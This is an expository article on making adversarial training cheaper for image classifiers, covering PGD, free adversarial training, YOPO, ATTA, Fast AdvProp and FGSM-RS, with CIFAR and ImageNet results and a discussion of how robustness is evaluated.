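# Computationally efficient adversarial training: from image classifiers to large language and multimodal models

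## What adversarial training is and why it costs so much

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model robust by training it on inputs altered to make it fail. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which assign a label such as "dog" or "truck" to a picture, and later adapted it to language models and to multimodal models, which take in both images and text. It is one of the few defenses that remained effective when other researchers tried to break it. It is also slow, because the training program has to compute new altered inputs at every update to fool the current version of the model. With the standard method, computing these inputs takes several times as much work as the update itself.

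An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) mentions tape on a stop sign that confuses a car's sign recognizer, but the change can also be too small for a person to notice. An attack is targeted if it aims for one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it; in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Work on adversarial training mostly assumes the white-box case, which is harder to defend against.

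Robustness only has meaning relative to a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows and may change. For images, researchers usually use an ℓ∞ bound, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. On the 0–255 pixel scale, ε = 8/255 allows each value to shift by up to eight levels. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) concede in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that real attackers would probably not respect such a limit, but researchers use it because it makes defenses easy to compare.

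Most of the comparisons use three collections of labeled images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, at the same size, in 100 classes, so each class has far fewer examples. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution.

### The min–max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

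$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and y for its correct label. 𝒟 is the distribution of images and their labels, and 𝔼 is the average over it. The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one per pixel value, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

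The inner maximization is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If the maximum loss for an image is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on that image, whatever algorithm an attacker uses. But this guarantee requires the true maximum, which takes too much computation to find for a sizeable deep network, so all practical methods rely on approximations.

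### FGSM and PGD

The cheapest approximation treats the loss as a linear function of the image. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to x, so that the entry g_i is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel value i rises. If the loss is linear inside the budget, then

$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y) = L(\theta,\,x,\,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each δ_i can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximize the terms one at a time. A term is largest when δ_i has its full size and the same sign as g_i. The best perturbation is therefore

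$$\delta^{*} = \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

and it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the |g_i|. This is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

Their argument also explains how tiny changes can do so much damage. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the sign perturbation moves the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε is fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), so at ε = 8/255 the score can move by about 96m, although no single value changes by more than about 3% of its range. FGSM is exact for logistic regression because the loss depends only on a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with a large budget of 0.25 on a logistic regression model that classified handwritten digits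 as 3s or 7s, raising the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

A deep network's loss bends inside the budget, and one long step can land somewhere much less damaging than the linear picture predicts. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes K shorter steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result back into the budget. (The name comes from minimization; the attack climbs.) With PGD as the attack, training runs as follows, where τ is the learning rate:

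```
for each minibatch (x, y):
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
    repeat K times:                          # inner maximization
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
        δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x            # keep pixel values valid
    h ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − τ · h                            # outer minimization
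```

Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. To test the attack, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The endpoints were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better than PGD.

The weight update in the last two lines treats δ as a constant, though the best δ depends on θ. Danskin's theorem permits this when the loss is smooth and δ is a true maximizer, but neither condition holds for these networks. The case for using the update anyway is that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training in experiments.

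### Counting the cost

The natural unit of compute is one forward-backward pass, where the forward pass computes the loss and the backward pass computes its gradient. An ordinary weight update needs one pass. PGD-K training needs K + 1, with K for the attack and one for the weight update, so PGD-7 needs eight. The K attack passes must run in sequence because each step starts where the previous one ended. More hardware can process more images at once, but it cannot run these steps in parallel.

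The count assumes that every pass takes the same time, and measured training times are close to what it predicts. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 780 minutes (13 hours) for ordinary training of a CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes (nearly four days) for PGD-7, about seven times as long, even though CIFAR-10 images are very small. Adversarial training often needs a larger network too, which adds to the training time. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could fail to learn anything and predict a single class for every image, although the same networks learned well from unaltered images.

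Adversarial training against multi-step attacks on ImageNet took more compute than most laboratories had. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had produced ImageNet models that were robust to single-step attacks but still vulnerable to multi-step ones. Kannan and colleagues trained against PGD, a multi-step attack, using 53 machines with one Nvidia P100 GPU each for about six days. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used PGD with 30 steps and 128 of the newer V100 GPUs. Training took about 38 hours for a 101-layer network and about 52 hours for a 152-layer one. It ran for 110 epochs, and in each epoch every image needed 30 forward-backward passes for the attack and one to update the model, which comes to about 4.4 billion passes in total.

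### Testing against stronger attacks

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is weak, so accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack. A model also has thousands of updates in which to adapt to the attack it trains on. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, trained on PGD-7, classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Networks trained on FGSM at large ε could do well against FGSM but had no robustness to PGD. Kurakin and colleagues saw models score higher on one-step adversarial examples than on clean images. They called this label leaking, because the attack uses the true label to build the perturbation and the model learns to infer the label from the perturbation.

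Adversarial logit pairing became a cautionary example of testing a defense with too few attack steps. Logits are the scores a network gives each class before it turns them into probabilities, and Kannan and colleagues added a penalty that pulls together the logits of an image and its attacked version. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 16/255, up from 3.9% with adversarial training alone, under targeted attacks of at most ten steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the released models and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from different, unreleased models. The penalty had made the loss surface bumpier, so the attack needed more steps to succeed. The best network of Xie and colleagues was far more robust at the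 same ε, with 55.7% accuracy after ten steps and 42.6% after 2,000.

PGD can fail no matter how many steps it takes. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to move in. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to catch such cases without tuning by the user. It combines four attacks. The first is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls. The second runs the same algorithm on a loss that rescaling the logits does not affect, targeting nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search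 instead of gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model had 89% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the rescaling-proof attack. The public CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which suggests that PGD training works fairly well. AutoAttack then became the usual test. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack scores for more than 120 defenses, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it in its experiments.

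### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images). The CIFAR-10 network that reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training reached 87.3% with PGD-7 training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple problem in which some such loss is unavoidable. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, agrees with it 95% of the time. Each of the many other features is random noise whose average is shifted toward the label by a tiny amount η. A classifier that averages all these weak features is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who may move each feature by 2η can shift all the weak features toward the wrong label, which makes this classifier almost always wrong. The same attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier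 that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

In this problem, any classifier with a clean error rate of c has robust accuracy of at most 19c, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. More data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. It is less clear whether photographs have the same structure. People seem to recognize objects both accurately and robustly, which suggests that a classifier could do both. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore the brittle features those models use.

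Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the trade-off adjustable. They split the robust error into the ordinary error and a boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, minimizes the ordinary loss plus a weighted penalty on the largest change in prediction that a perturbation within the budget can cause. A larger weight increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. TRADES does not reduce computation, because finding the largest change is again an inner maximization.

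### Whether a cheaper attack would do

Nearly all of the extra computation comes from the K attack steps, and the practitioner chooses K. When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear inside the budget, and Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM then produces nearly the same examples as PGD with far less computation. At the larger budgets people wanted to defend against, their FGSM-trained networks failed completely against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, later named a sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. But PGD-7 also only approximates the inner maximization, and it works, so the maximization does not have to be exact. Researchers did not know how rough the approximation could be, or whether one or two passes per update, or gradients reused from the weight update as in free adversarial training, could replace the eight passes PGD-7 needs.

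## Reusing gradients to make attacks nearly free

Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes nearly all of the extra computation by getting the gradients for both the weights and the pixels from one backward pass. A backward pass starts at the loss and works back through the network one layer at a time. Once it reaches the first layer's weights, one more small step gives the pixel gradient. PGD-7 training uses its seven attack passes only for pixel gradients, though each could also have produced a weight gradient.

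### One backward pass, two updates

With the same symbols as for PGD training, the algorithm is:

```
δ ← 0
repeat (number of epochs ÷ m) times:
    for each minibatch (x, y):
        repeat m times:                       # minibatch replay
            run one forward-backward pass on L(θ, x + δ, y)
            h ← gradient with respect to θ
            g ← gradient with respect to x    # same backward pass
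            θ ← θ − τ · h
            δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(g), −ε, ε)
```

One pass moves the perturbation by only one step, whereas PGD is strong because it takes several. Shafahi and colleagues therefore train on each minibatch m times in a row, which they call minibatch replay. Each replay updates the weights and moves the perturbation one more step. The steps have the full length ε, so each entry of δ is always −ε, 0 or ε.

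Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8, a 205-epoch run is cut to about 26 epochs, and each image still goes through about 205 passes. PGD-7 would take 1,640 passes per image over 205 epochs.

After the last replay, the next minibatch starts from the perturbation computed for the previous one. Wong and colleagues saw little reason to expect that perturbation to suit the new images. Among the starting points they tested in one-step training on CIFAR-10, the previous minibatch's perturbation gave 42.37% robust accuracy, random noise gave 44.01%, and zero gave 0%. The carried-over perturbation seems to help mainly because it is not zero, which is the idea behind FGSM-RS.

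### What replay risks

A network that sees the same images several times in a row may overfit to them. Shafahi and colleagues also worried about catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier. In the worst case, all the informative images of one class fall into the first few minibatches, and the network sees no more useful examples of that class for most of the epoch.

To measure the effect of replay alone, they trained networks on unaltered images with different values of m. Small values lowered accuracy only slightly, but large ones lowered it steeply. Even at m = 16, though, replay lowered clean accuracy less than PGD-7 adversarial training did. In *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) found signs that the free method can leave a smaller gap between training and test performance than standard adversarial training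 over a similar number of iterations.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

The table gives Shafahi and colleagues' results on the two CIFAR datasets. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD-20, with ten random restarts on CIFAR-10 and a single run on CIFAR-100.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Minutes | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 | 78.84% | 0.00% | 811 |
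| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 | 69.20% | 15.37% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 40.73% | 800 | 65.28% | 20.64% | 767 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 | 62.13% | 25.88% | 780 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 45.94% | 785 | 59.27% | 25.15% | 776 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 | 59.87% | 22.76% | 5,157 |

On CIFAR-10, free adversarial training with m = 8 took a seventh of the time of PGD-7 training and produced a model that was slightly more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, it was better on both measures. A larger m adds no training time, but it lowers clean accuracy, and robustness stops improving after m = 8.

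Shafahi and colleagues also plotted the loss around some test images. The surface was about as smooth as a PGD-7 network's and lacked the bumps that had made adversarial logit pairing look stronger than it was. The robustness also held up when Pan and Yao (2026) tested a smaller network with AutoAttack in *FastAT Benchmark*, measuring 44.34% robust accuracy.

However, the sevenfold speedup depends on how long PGD training runs. Wong and colleagues shortened training with lower-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate, which rises to a peak and then falls to zero. PGD-7 then reached 45% robust accuracy in 10 epochs. Free adversarial training with m = 8 needed 80 epochs, which is also 10 trips through the dataset, because each trip makes eight passes over every image. Both methods took about 17.5 minutes.

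On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues trained a 50-layer network, ResNet-50, in under 50 hours on one workstation with four P100 GPUs. Earlier projects had used 53 and 128 GPUs, but the comparison is loose because they defended against much larger perturbations (up to 16/255 instead of 2/255), though only in targeted attacks, which are easier to resist. With m = 4, the network reached 64.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.4% under PGD-100. Raising m to 8 lowered these figures to 58.1% and 40.0%. One possible reason is that a larger m leaves fewer passes through the data, since m = 4 already cuts this run's 92 epochs to 23.

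On ImageNet, free adversarial training was faster than PGD training but less accurate. With a 50-layer network and ε = 4/255, PGD-2 training gave 64.1% clean and 36.3% robust accuracy in 10,435 minutes, while free training gave 60.2% and 31.8% in 3,016 minutes. A 152-layer network trained with the free method nearly matched the PGD-2 results, at 64.4% and 36.0%, but took about 2.4 times as long to train as the 50-layer network, or roughly 70% of the PGD-2 time.

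Researchers were still using the method to save compute in December 2025. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 ImageNet models with it, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They found that attacks built on robust models fool other models more often than attacks built on ordinary models do. They kept m = 4 and ε = 2/255 but took attack steps of 0.6 pixel levels instead of 2. Their ResNet-50 reached 31.5% under PGD-20, well below the 43% of Shafahi and colleagues. They also used little data augmentation for such networks and used the loss on clean images to decide when to stop training. Either choice may have contributed to the difference.

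### YOPO: updating the perturbation through the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, found a different way to save work, at about the same time. Their method, YOPO, takes several attack steps per full pass by running most of them through the first layer only. Let f₀ be the first layer, with weights θ₀, and let z = f₀(x + δ, θ₀) be its output. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attack needs is

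$$\nabla_{\delta} L = J(\delta)^{\top} p, \qquad p = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

where J(δ) is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to δ. Computing p takes a full forward-backward pass, while J involves only one layer and is cheap. YOPO computes p once, holds it fixed for n attack steps, and then computes it again.

Zhang and colleagues justify this with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from optimal control theory, which studies how to steer a system over time. They treat each layer as a time step, so that layer t turns the state x_t into x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t, θ_t). The weights θ_t are the controls at that step. The attacker has a control too, the perturbation δ, but it enters only at the first step. According to the principle, an optimal solution comes with a vector p_t for every step, and the controls at each step optimize a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

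$$H_t = p_{t+1}\cdot f_t(x_t,\theta_t)$$

Here p_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to x_t, and the formula omits any penalty on the weights. (Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign.) Each layer's weights minimize that layer's H_t, and the attacker's perturbation δ maximizes H₀ = p₁ · f₀(x + δ, θ₀). Only the first layer's weights appear in H₀, so the later layers affect the attacker's problem only through p₁, which is the p that YOPO holds fixed.

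This argument supports YOPO but does not prove that it works. The principle describes an optimum, where p₁ has its correct value, but during an attack p₁ changes whenever δ does. The theorem also assumes smooth layers, and the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, is not smooth at zero. If the first layer is a plain convolution, J does not depend on δ, so the n steps all point in the same direction and add up to one step n times as long.

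YOPO-m-n makes m full passes and takes n first-layer steps after each. YOPO-5-3 therefore makes 15 perturbation updates with five full passes, while PGD-10 needs eleven full passes for 10 updates. YOPO also adds up the weight gradients from its m passes and uses the sum for one weight update.

With n = 1, YOPO is almost the same as free adversarial training, except that the latter updates the weights after every pass. Zhang and colleagues delay the update because of momentum, a running average of past gradients that smooths the weight updates. They warn that overfitting becomes a serious problem if this average builds up over several altered versions of the same images. FreeLB, an adversarial training method for language models, also accumulates weight gradients over its attack steps before updating.

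On CIFAR-10, with a wider and deeper network than the one in the table, YOPO-5-3 reached 47.98% accuracy under PGD-20 after 476 minutes of training, while PGD-10 training took 2,713 minutes to reach 47.04%. Skipping layers explains only part of the speedup. An epoch of YOPO-5-3 takes about as much computation as an epoch of PGD-5, yet PGD-5 took 1,574 minutes, so much of the saving must come from training for fewer epochs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that YOPO makes more progress per epoch because it uses the weight gradients that PGD discards.

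In the same comparison, free adversarial training with m = 8 reached 47.00% in 667 minutes. Shafahi and colleagues then retrained with YOPO's network type and batch size, using m = 10, and got 48.03%. The two methods are about equally robust, and YOPO was somewhat faster with the settings its developers chose.

### ATTA: carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

Both methods build most of each attack within a single visit to a minibatch. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces ATTA, which instead spreads the attack over many epochs. It saves a perturbation for every training image and continues from it when the image comes up again.

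The method relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. A network changes little from one epoch to the next, so an attack made on last epoch's version should still work. Zheng and colleagues tested this with versions of a network saved one, two and three epochs earlier. Attacks made on these versions were nearly as effective against the current one, with ratios above 0.93 on both measures. Attacks made on networks trained from other random seeds transferred less well. On CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch over ten epochs raised the loss as much as 12 PGD steps from scratch.

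Zheng and colleagues point out that transferability may also explain why free adversarial training works. Each perturbation is used on weights only one update newer than those it was computed for.

Reusing saved perturbations creates two problems. The first is that training programs usually crop and flip images at random, so a perturbation from the last epoch no longer lines up with the image. ATTA records each transformation, reverses it on the perturbation, and stores the result on a padded copy of the image. The reversal raised robust accuracy from 42.55% to 50.96%. Turning off cropping and flipping gave only 41.64%. The second problem is that the model's weights change quickly early in training, which makes old perturbations useless. On CIFAR-10, ATTA therefore starts over from small random perturbations every ten epochs.

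Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 using one type of GPU. ATTA-1, which takes one attack step per epoch, reached 50.96% accuracy under PGD-20 after 134 minutes of training. YOPO-5-3 reached 48.24% in 335 minutes, free adversarial training 47.68% in 640, and PGD-10 47.07% in 2,027. When ATTA also took ten steps, it reached 54.33% in 690 minutes. These gains may not come from the saved perturbations alone, because ATTA trained for 40 epochs with its own learning-rate schedule while the other methods used the settings their developers recommended. Zheng and colleagues also tried YOPO combined with TRADES, but could not get its developers' published code to converge.

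The methods differ in how much they do each time a minibatch comes up, and in what they keep afterward:

| Method | Full passes per visit | Perturbation updates | Weight updates | Kept for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 8 | 7 | 1 | Nothing |
| Free, m = 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | One minibatch of perturbations |
| YOPO-5-3 | 5 | 15, through the first layer | 1 | Nothing |
| ATTA-1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | One perturbation per training image |

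Each visit takes as much computation with free adversarial training as with PGD-7, so free adversarial training saves computation only by making fewer visits. ATTA reduces the computation per visit but needs storage that grows with the dataset. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, padded to 40 by 40 pixels, require 240 million values, or about one gigabyte at four bytes each. ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels requires about 193 billion values, or 193 gigabytes even at one byte each. Zheng and colleagues still trained an ImageNet model with two attack steps per epoch, in 97 hours on a single GPU. Its 43.5% accuracy under PGD-100 matched that of free adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was almost four points lower.

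### When batch normalization breaks gradient reuse

Sharing a backward pass can go wrong in networks with batch normalization, which rescales internal values by their mean and variance. These statistics come from the current minibatch during training, but at test time the network uses running averages saved from training.

*Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) speeds up AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary and corrupted photographs rather than to defend against attacks. AdvProp has separate batch normalization layers for clean and adversarial images, and with five attack steps it takes seven times as much computation as ordinary training. Fast AdvProp attacks only a fifth of the images, takes one attack step, and reuses the attack's backward pass for the weight update. It also cuts the number of epochs from 105 to 87, so that the total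 computation equals that of ordinary training.

Attack programs usually run the network in test mode, with the running averages. When Mei and colleagues combined this with gradient reuse, training became unstable and the loss became "not a number", the code for an invalid result. They suspected this happened because part of the weight gradient was computed with running averages and the rest with minibatch statistics.

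Mei and colleagues switched the attack to minibatch statistics, but training accuracy then rose to 88.0% on adversarial images, compared with 73.3% on clean ones. Adversarial images should be harder to classify, so the network had to be getting their labels some other way, a new form of label leaking. With minibatch statistics, the output for each image, and therefore the attack on it, depends on all the other images in the minibatch. A network that then trains on the same group of images can pick up clues to their labels from the perturbations. They fixed this by shuffling the adversarial images among GPUs before the training pass. Each GPU computes its own statistics, so the images were no longer in the group for which the attack had been computed. Validation accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%.

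Free adversarial training also attacks and trains on the same minibatch, but its networks withstood PGD with restarts, so reusing gradients does not always cause serious leaking.

Fast AdvProp needed two more corrections. The attacked images now contributed two gradients per update, so Mei and colleagues halved the weight of each. They also scaled up the gradients of the batch normalization layers for adversarial images, because those layers saw only a fifth of the data. Without these changes, ImageNet accuracy was 76.2%, the same as with ordinary training. With them, Fast AdvProp kept roughly a third of the original AdvProp's benefit with a seventh of the computation. Accuracy rose to 76.5%, compared with 77.0% for the original. On a test set of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, the error score fell from 58.5 to 56.4, compared with 52.0 for the original.

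## Training on one-step attacks from a random start

If free adversarial training works mainly because its attacks do not start from zero, the same change might make ordinary FGSM training effective. Wong and colleagues therefore kept the single step but started it from a random point inside the budget. This method, called FGSM-RS or fast adversarial training, takes two passes per update. On CIFAR-10, networks trained this way withstood PGD about as well as the PGD-7 network that Mądry and colleagues had published.

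### Why researchers had given up on one-step training

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step attacks. It had 74.0% accuracy under such attacks at ε = 4/255, but only 7.5% under a multi-step version, barely above the 5.5% of an ordinary network.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how this could happen. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at the points FGSM finds. That loss can be low because the network resists every perturbation in the budget, or because the loss surface bends so sharply near each image that FGSM steps in a useless direction. The training objective does not favor the first solution over the second. Consistent with this explanation, one-step attacks computed on the adversarially trained network were weak even against undefended networks. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on one undefended network,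 compared with 39.2% for attacks computed on an ordinary network of the same type.

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random start too. Their attack, R+FGSM, first moves every pixel value up or down at random by α, and then spends the rest of the budget on a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

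Here z is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. With α = ε/2, the two moves either cancel or add up, so each value changes by 0 or ±ε. A targeted version of this attack gave Kurakin and colleagues' network an error rate of 64.8%, compared with 26.6% without the random move. Training on R+FGSM did not work well, however. On MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, a network trained this way scored above 90% against R+FGSM but 18.0% against PGD-20.

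### The algorithm

FGSM-RS draws its starting point from the whole budget and takes a longer step:

```
for each minibatch (x, y):
    δ ← random values, uniform between −ε and ε
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ    # first pass
    δ ← clip(δ + 1.25 ε · sign(g), −ε, ε)
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x                           # keep pixel values valid
    h ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ    # second pass
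    θ ← θ − τ · h
```

This is PGD training with K = 1 and an unusually long step, 10 pixel levels at ε = 8/255. If the gradient is positive for a pixel value and the random start shifted that value by −8 levels, the final shift is +2. If the start shifted it by anywhere from −2 to +8, the step reaches or passes the limit, and clipping sets the shift to +8. About five eighths of the values therefore end on the boundary of the budget, and the rest end between 2 and 8 levels from their original value in the direction of the gradient.

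An epoch of FGSM-RS takes as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training, compared with eight for PGD-7. Unlike free adversarial training, FGSM-RS discards the weight gradient from the first pass, but it doesn't need to replay minibatches.

### Which details matter

Wong and colleagues varied the attack's starting point and step size on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 to see which details the method depends on. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 30 epochs, which took about 12 minutes on one GPU, and tested it using PGD-50 with ten random restarts.

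| Starting perturbation | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| From the previous minibatch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Across a finer range of step sizes, robust accuracy increased with step size up to 10/255, but training with steps longer than 11/255 ended at 0% robust accuracy. A step of 16/255 is long enough to move every value to the boundary, wherever it started.

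Both zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal it, because the two failed networks classify unaltered images as well as the others do. Wong and colleagues found that they could detect it by running a five-step PGD attack on a single training minibatch at the end of each epoch. Stopping training when it was detected preserved some robustness, 38.86% with the zero start and 40.38% with the 16/255 step, but clean accuracy was then only about 71%.

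Wong and colleagues also tested which of their changes to R+FGSM mattered, using MNIST at ε = 0.3 and ten runs per variant. Training with the original R+FGSM averaged 34.58% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, as some runs did well and others failed completely. A full-length step alone did not help (26.53%). A uniform start alone raised the average to 72.92%, and the two changes together raised it to 86.21%, with a standard deviation under one point. They attributed the improvement to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) later rejected this explanation in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* and attributed the improvement to the perturbations' smaller average size.

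### Speedups that have nothing to do with the attack

The main result was a CIFAR-10 network with 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training. Earlier papers had reported 10 hours for free adversarial training and 80 hours for PGD. Much of that difference comes from techniques that Wong and colleagues took from DAWNBench, a competition to train ordinary classifiers quickly and cheaply.

One technique is the cyclic learning rate. With a suitable peak rate, a CIFAR-10 network converges in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. Wong and colleagues looked for the highest peak at which the loss did not diverge, which was 0.2 for FGSM-RS and PGD-7 but only 0.04 for free adversarial training. The other is mixed-precision arithmetic, in which the GPU does much of its work with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. This saves memory, and newer GPUs have special circuits that make it faster.

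Either technique works with any attack, so Wong and colleagues gave both to all three methods and looked for the shortest run that reached 45%. They also timed the original code of the two older methods on their own GPU:

| Training | Epochs | Passes per image | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, with speedups | 15 | 30 | 25.36 | 6.34 |
| PGD-7, with speedups | 10 | 80 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
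| Free, m = 8, with speedups | 80 | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,640 | 1,456.22 | 4,966 |
| Free, m = 8, original code | 205 | 205 | 197.77 | 674 |

(For free adversarial training, each replay of the data counts as an epoch.)

Training time falls from almost three and a half days with the original PGD-7 to 6.34 minutes with FGSM-RS, a factor of about 780. But PGD-7 with the speedups takes only 17.49 minutes, so the change of attack accounts for a factor of about 2.8 (17.49 ÷ 6.34) and everything else for a factor of 284.

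The ratio of 2.8 is close to the 2.7 expected from the number of passes. An epoch of PGD-7 takes 4.1 times as long as an epoch of FGSM-RS because it needs eight passes per image instead of two, but FGSM-RS needs 15 epochs and PGD-7 only 10. Over the whole training run, PGD-7 therefore makes 80 passes per image and FGSM-RS makes 30.

The factor of 284 is two factors multiplied together. Cutting the run from 205 epochs to 10 shortens it by a factor of 20.5, and each epoch is also 13.9 times faster. Mixed precision probably contributes less to the faster epochs than network size does, because the original code trains a much wider network. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) ran FGSM-RS on both kinds of network. Training took 12.35 minutes with PreAct ResNet-18 and 82.32 minutes with a wide network similar to the one Mądry and colleagues used.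 If network size accounts for a factor of nearly seven here too, mixed precision and differences in software account for only a factor of about two.

The comparison of minutes with days accurately reports two training runs, but it is little evidence of how much time one-step attacks save, because someone already training with PGD could have gotten most of the speedup without changing the attack.

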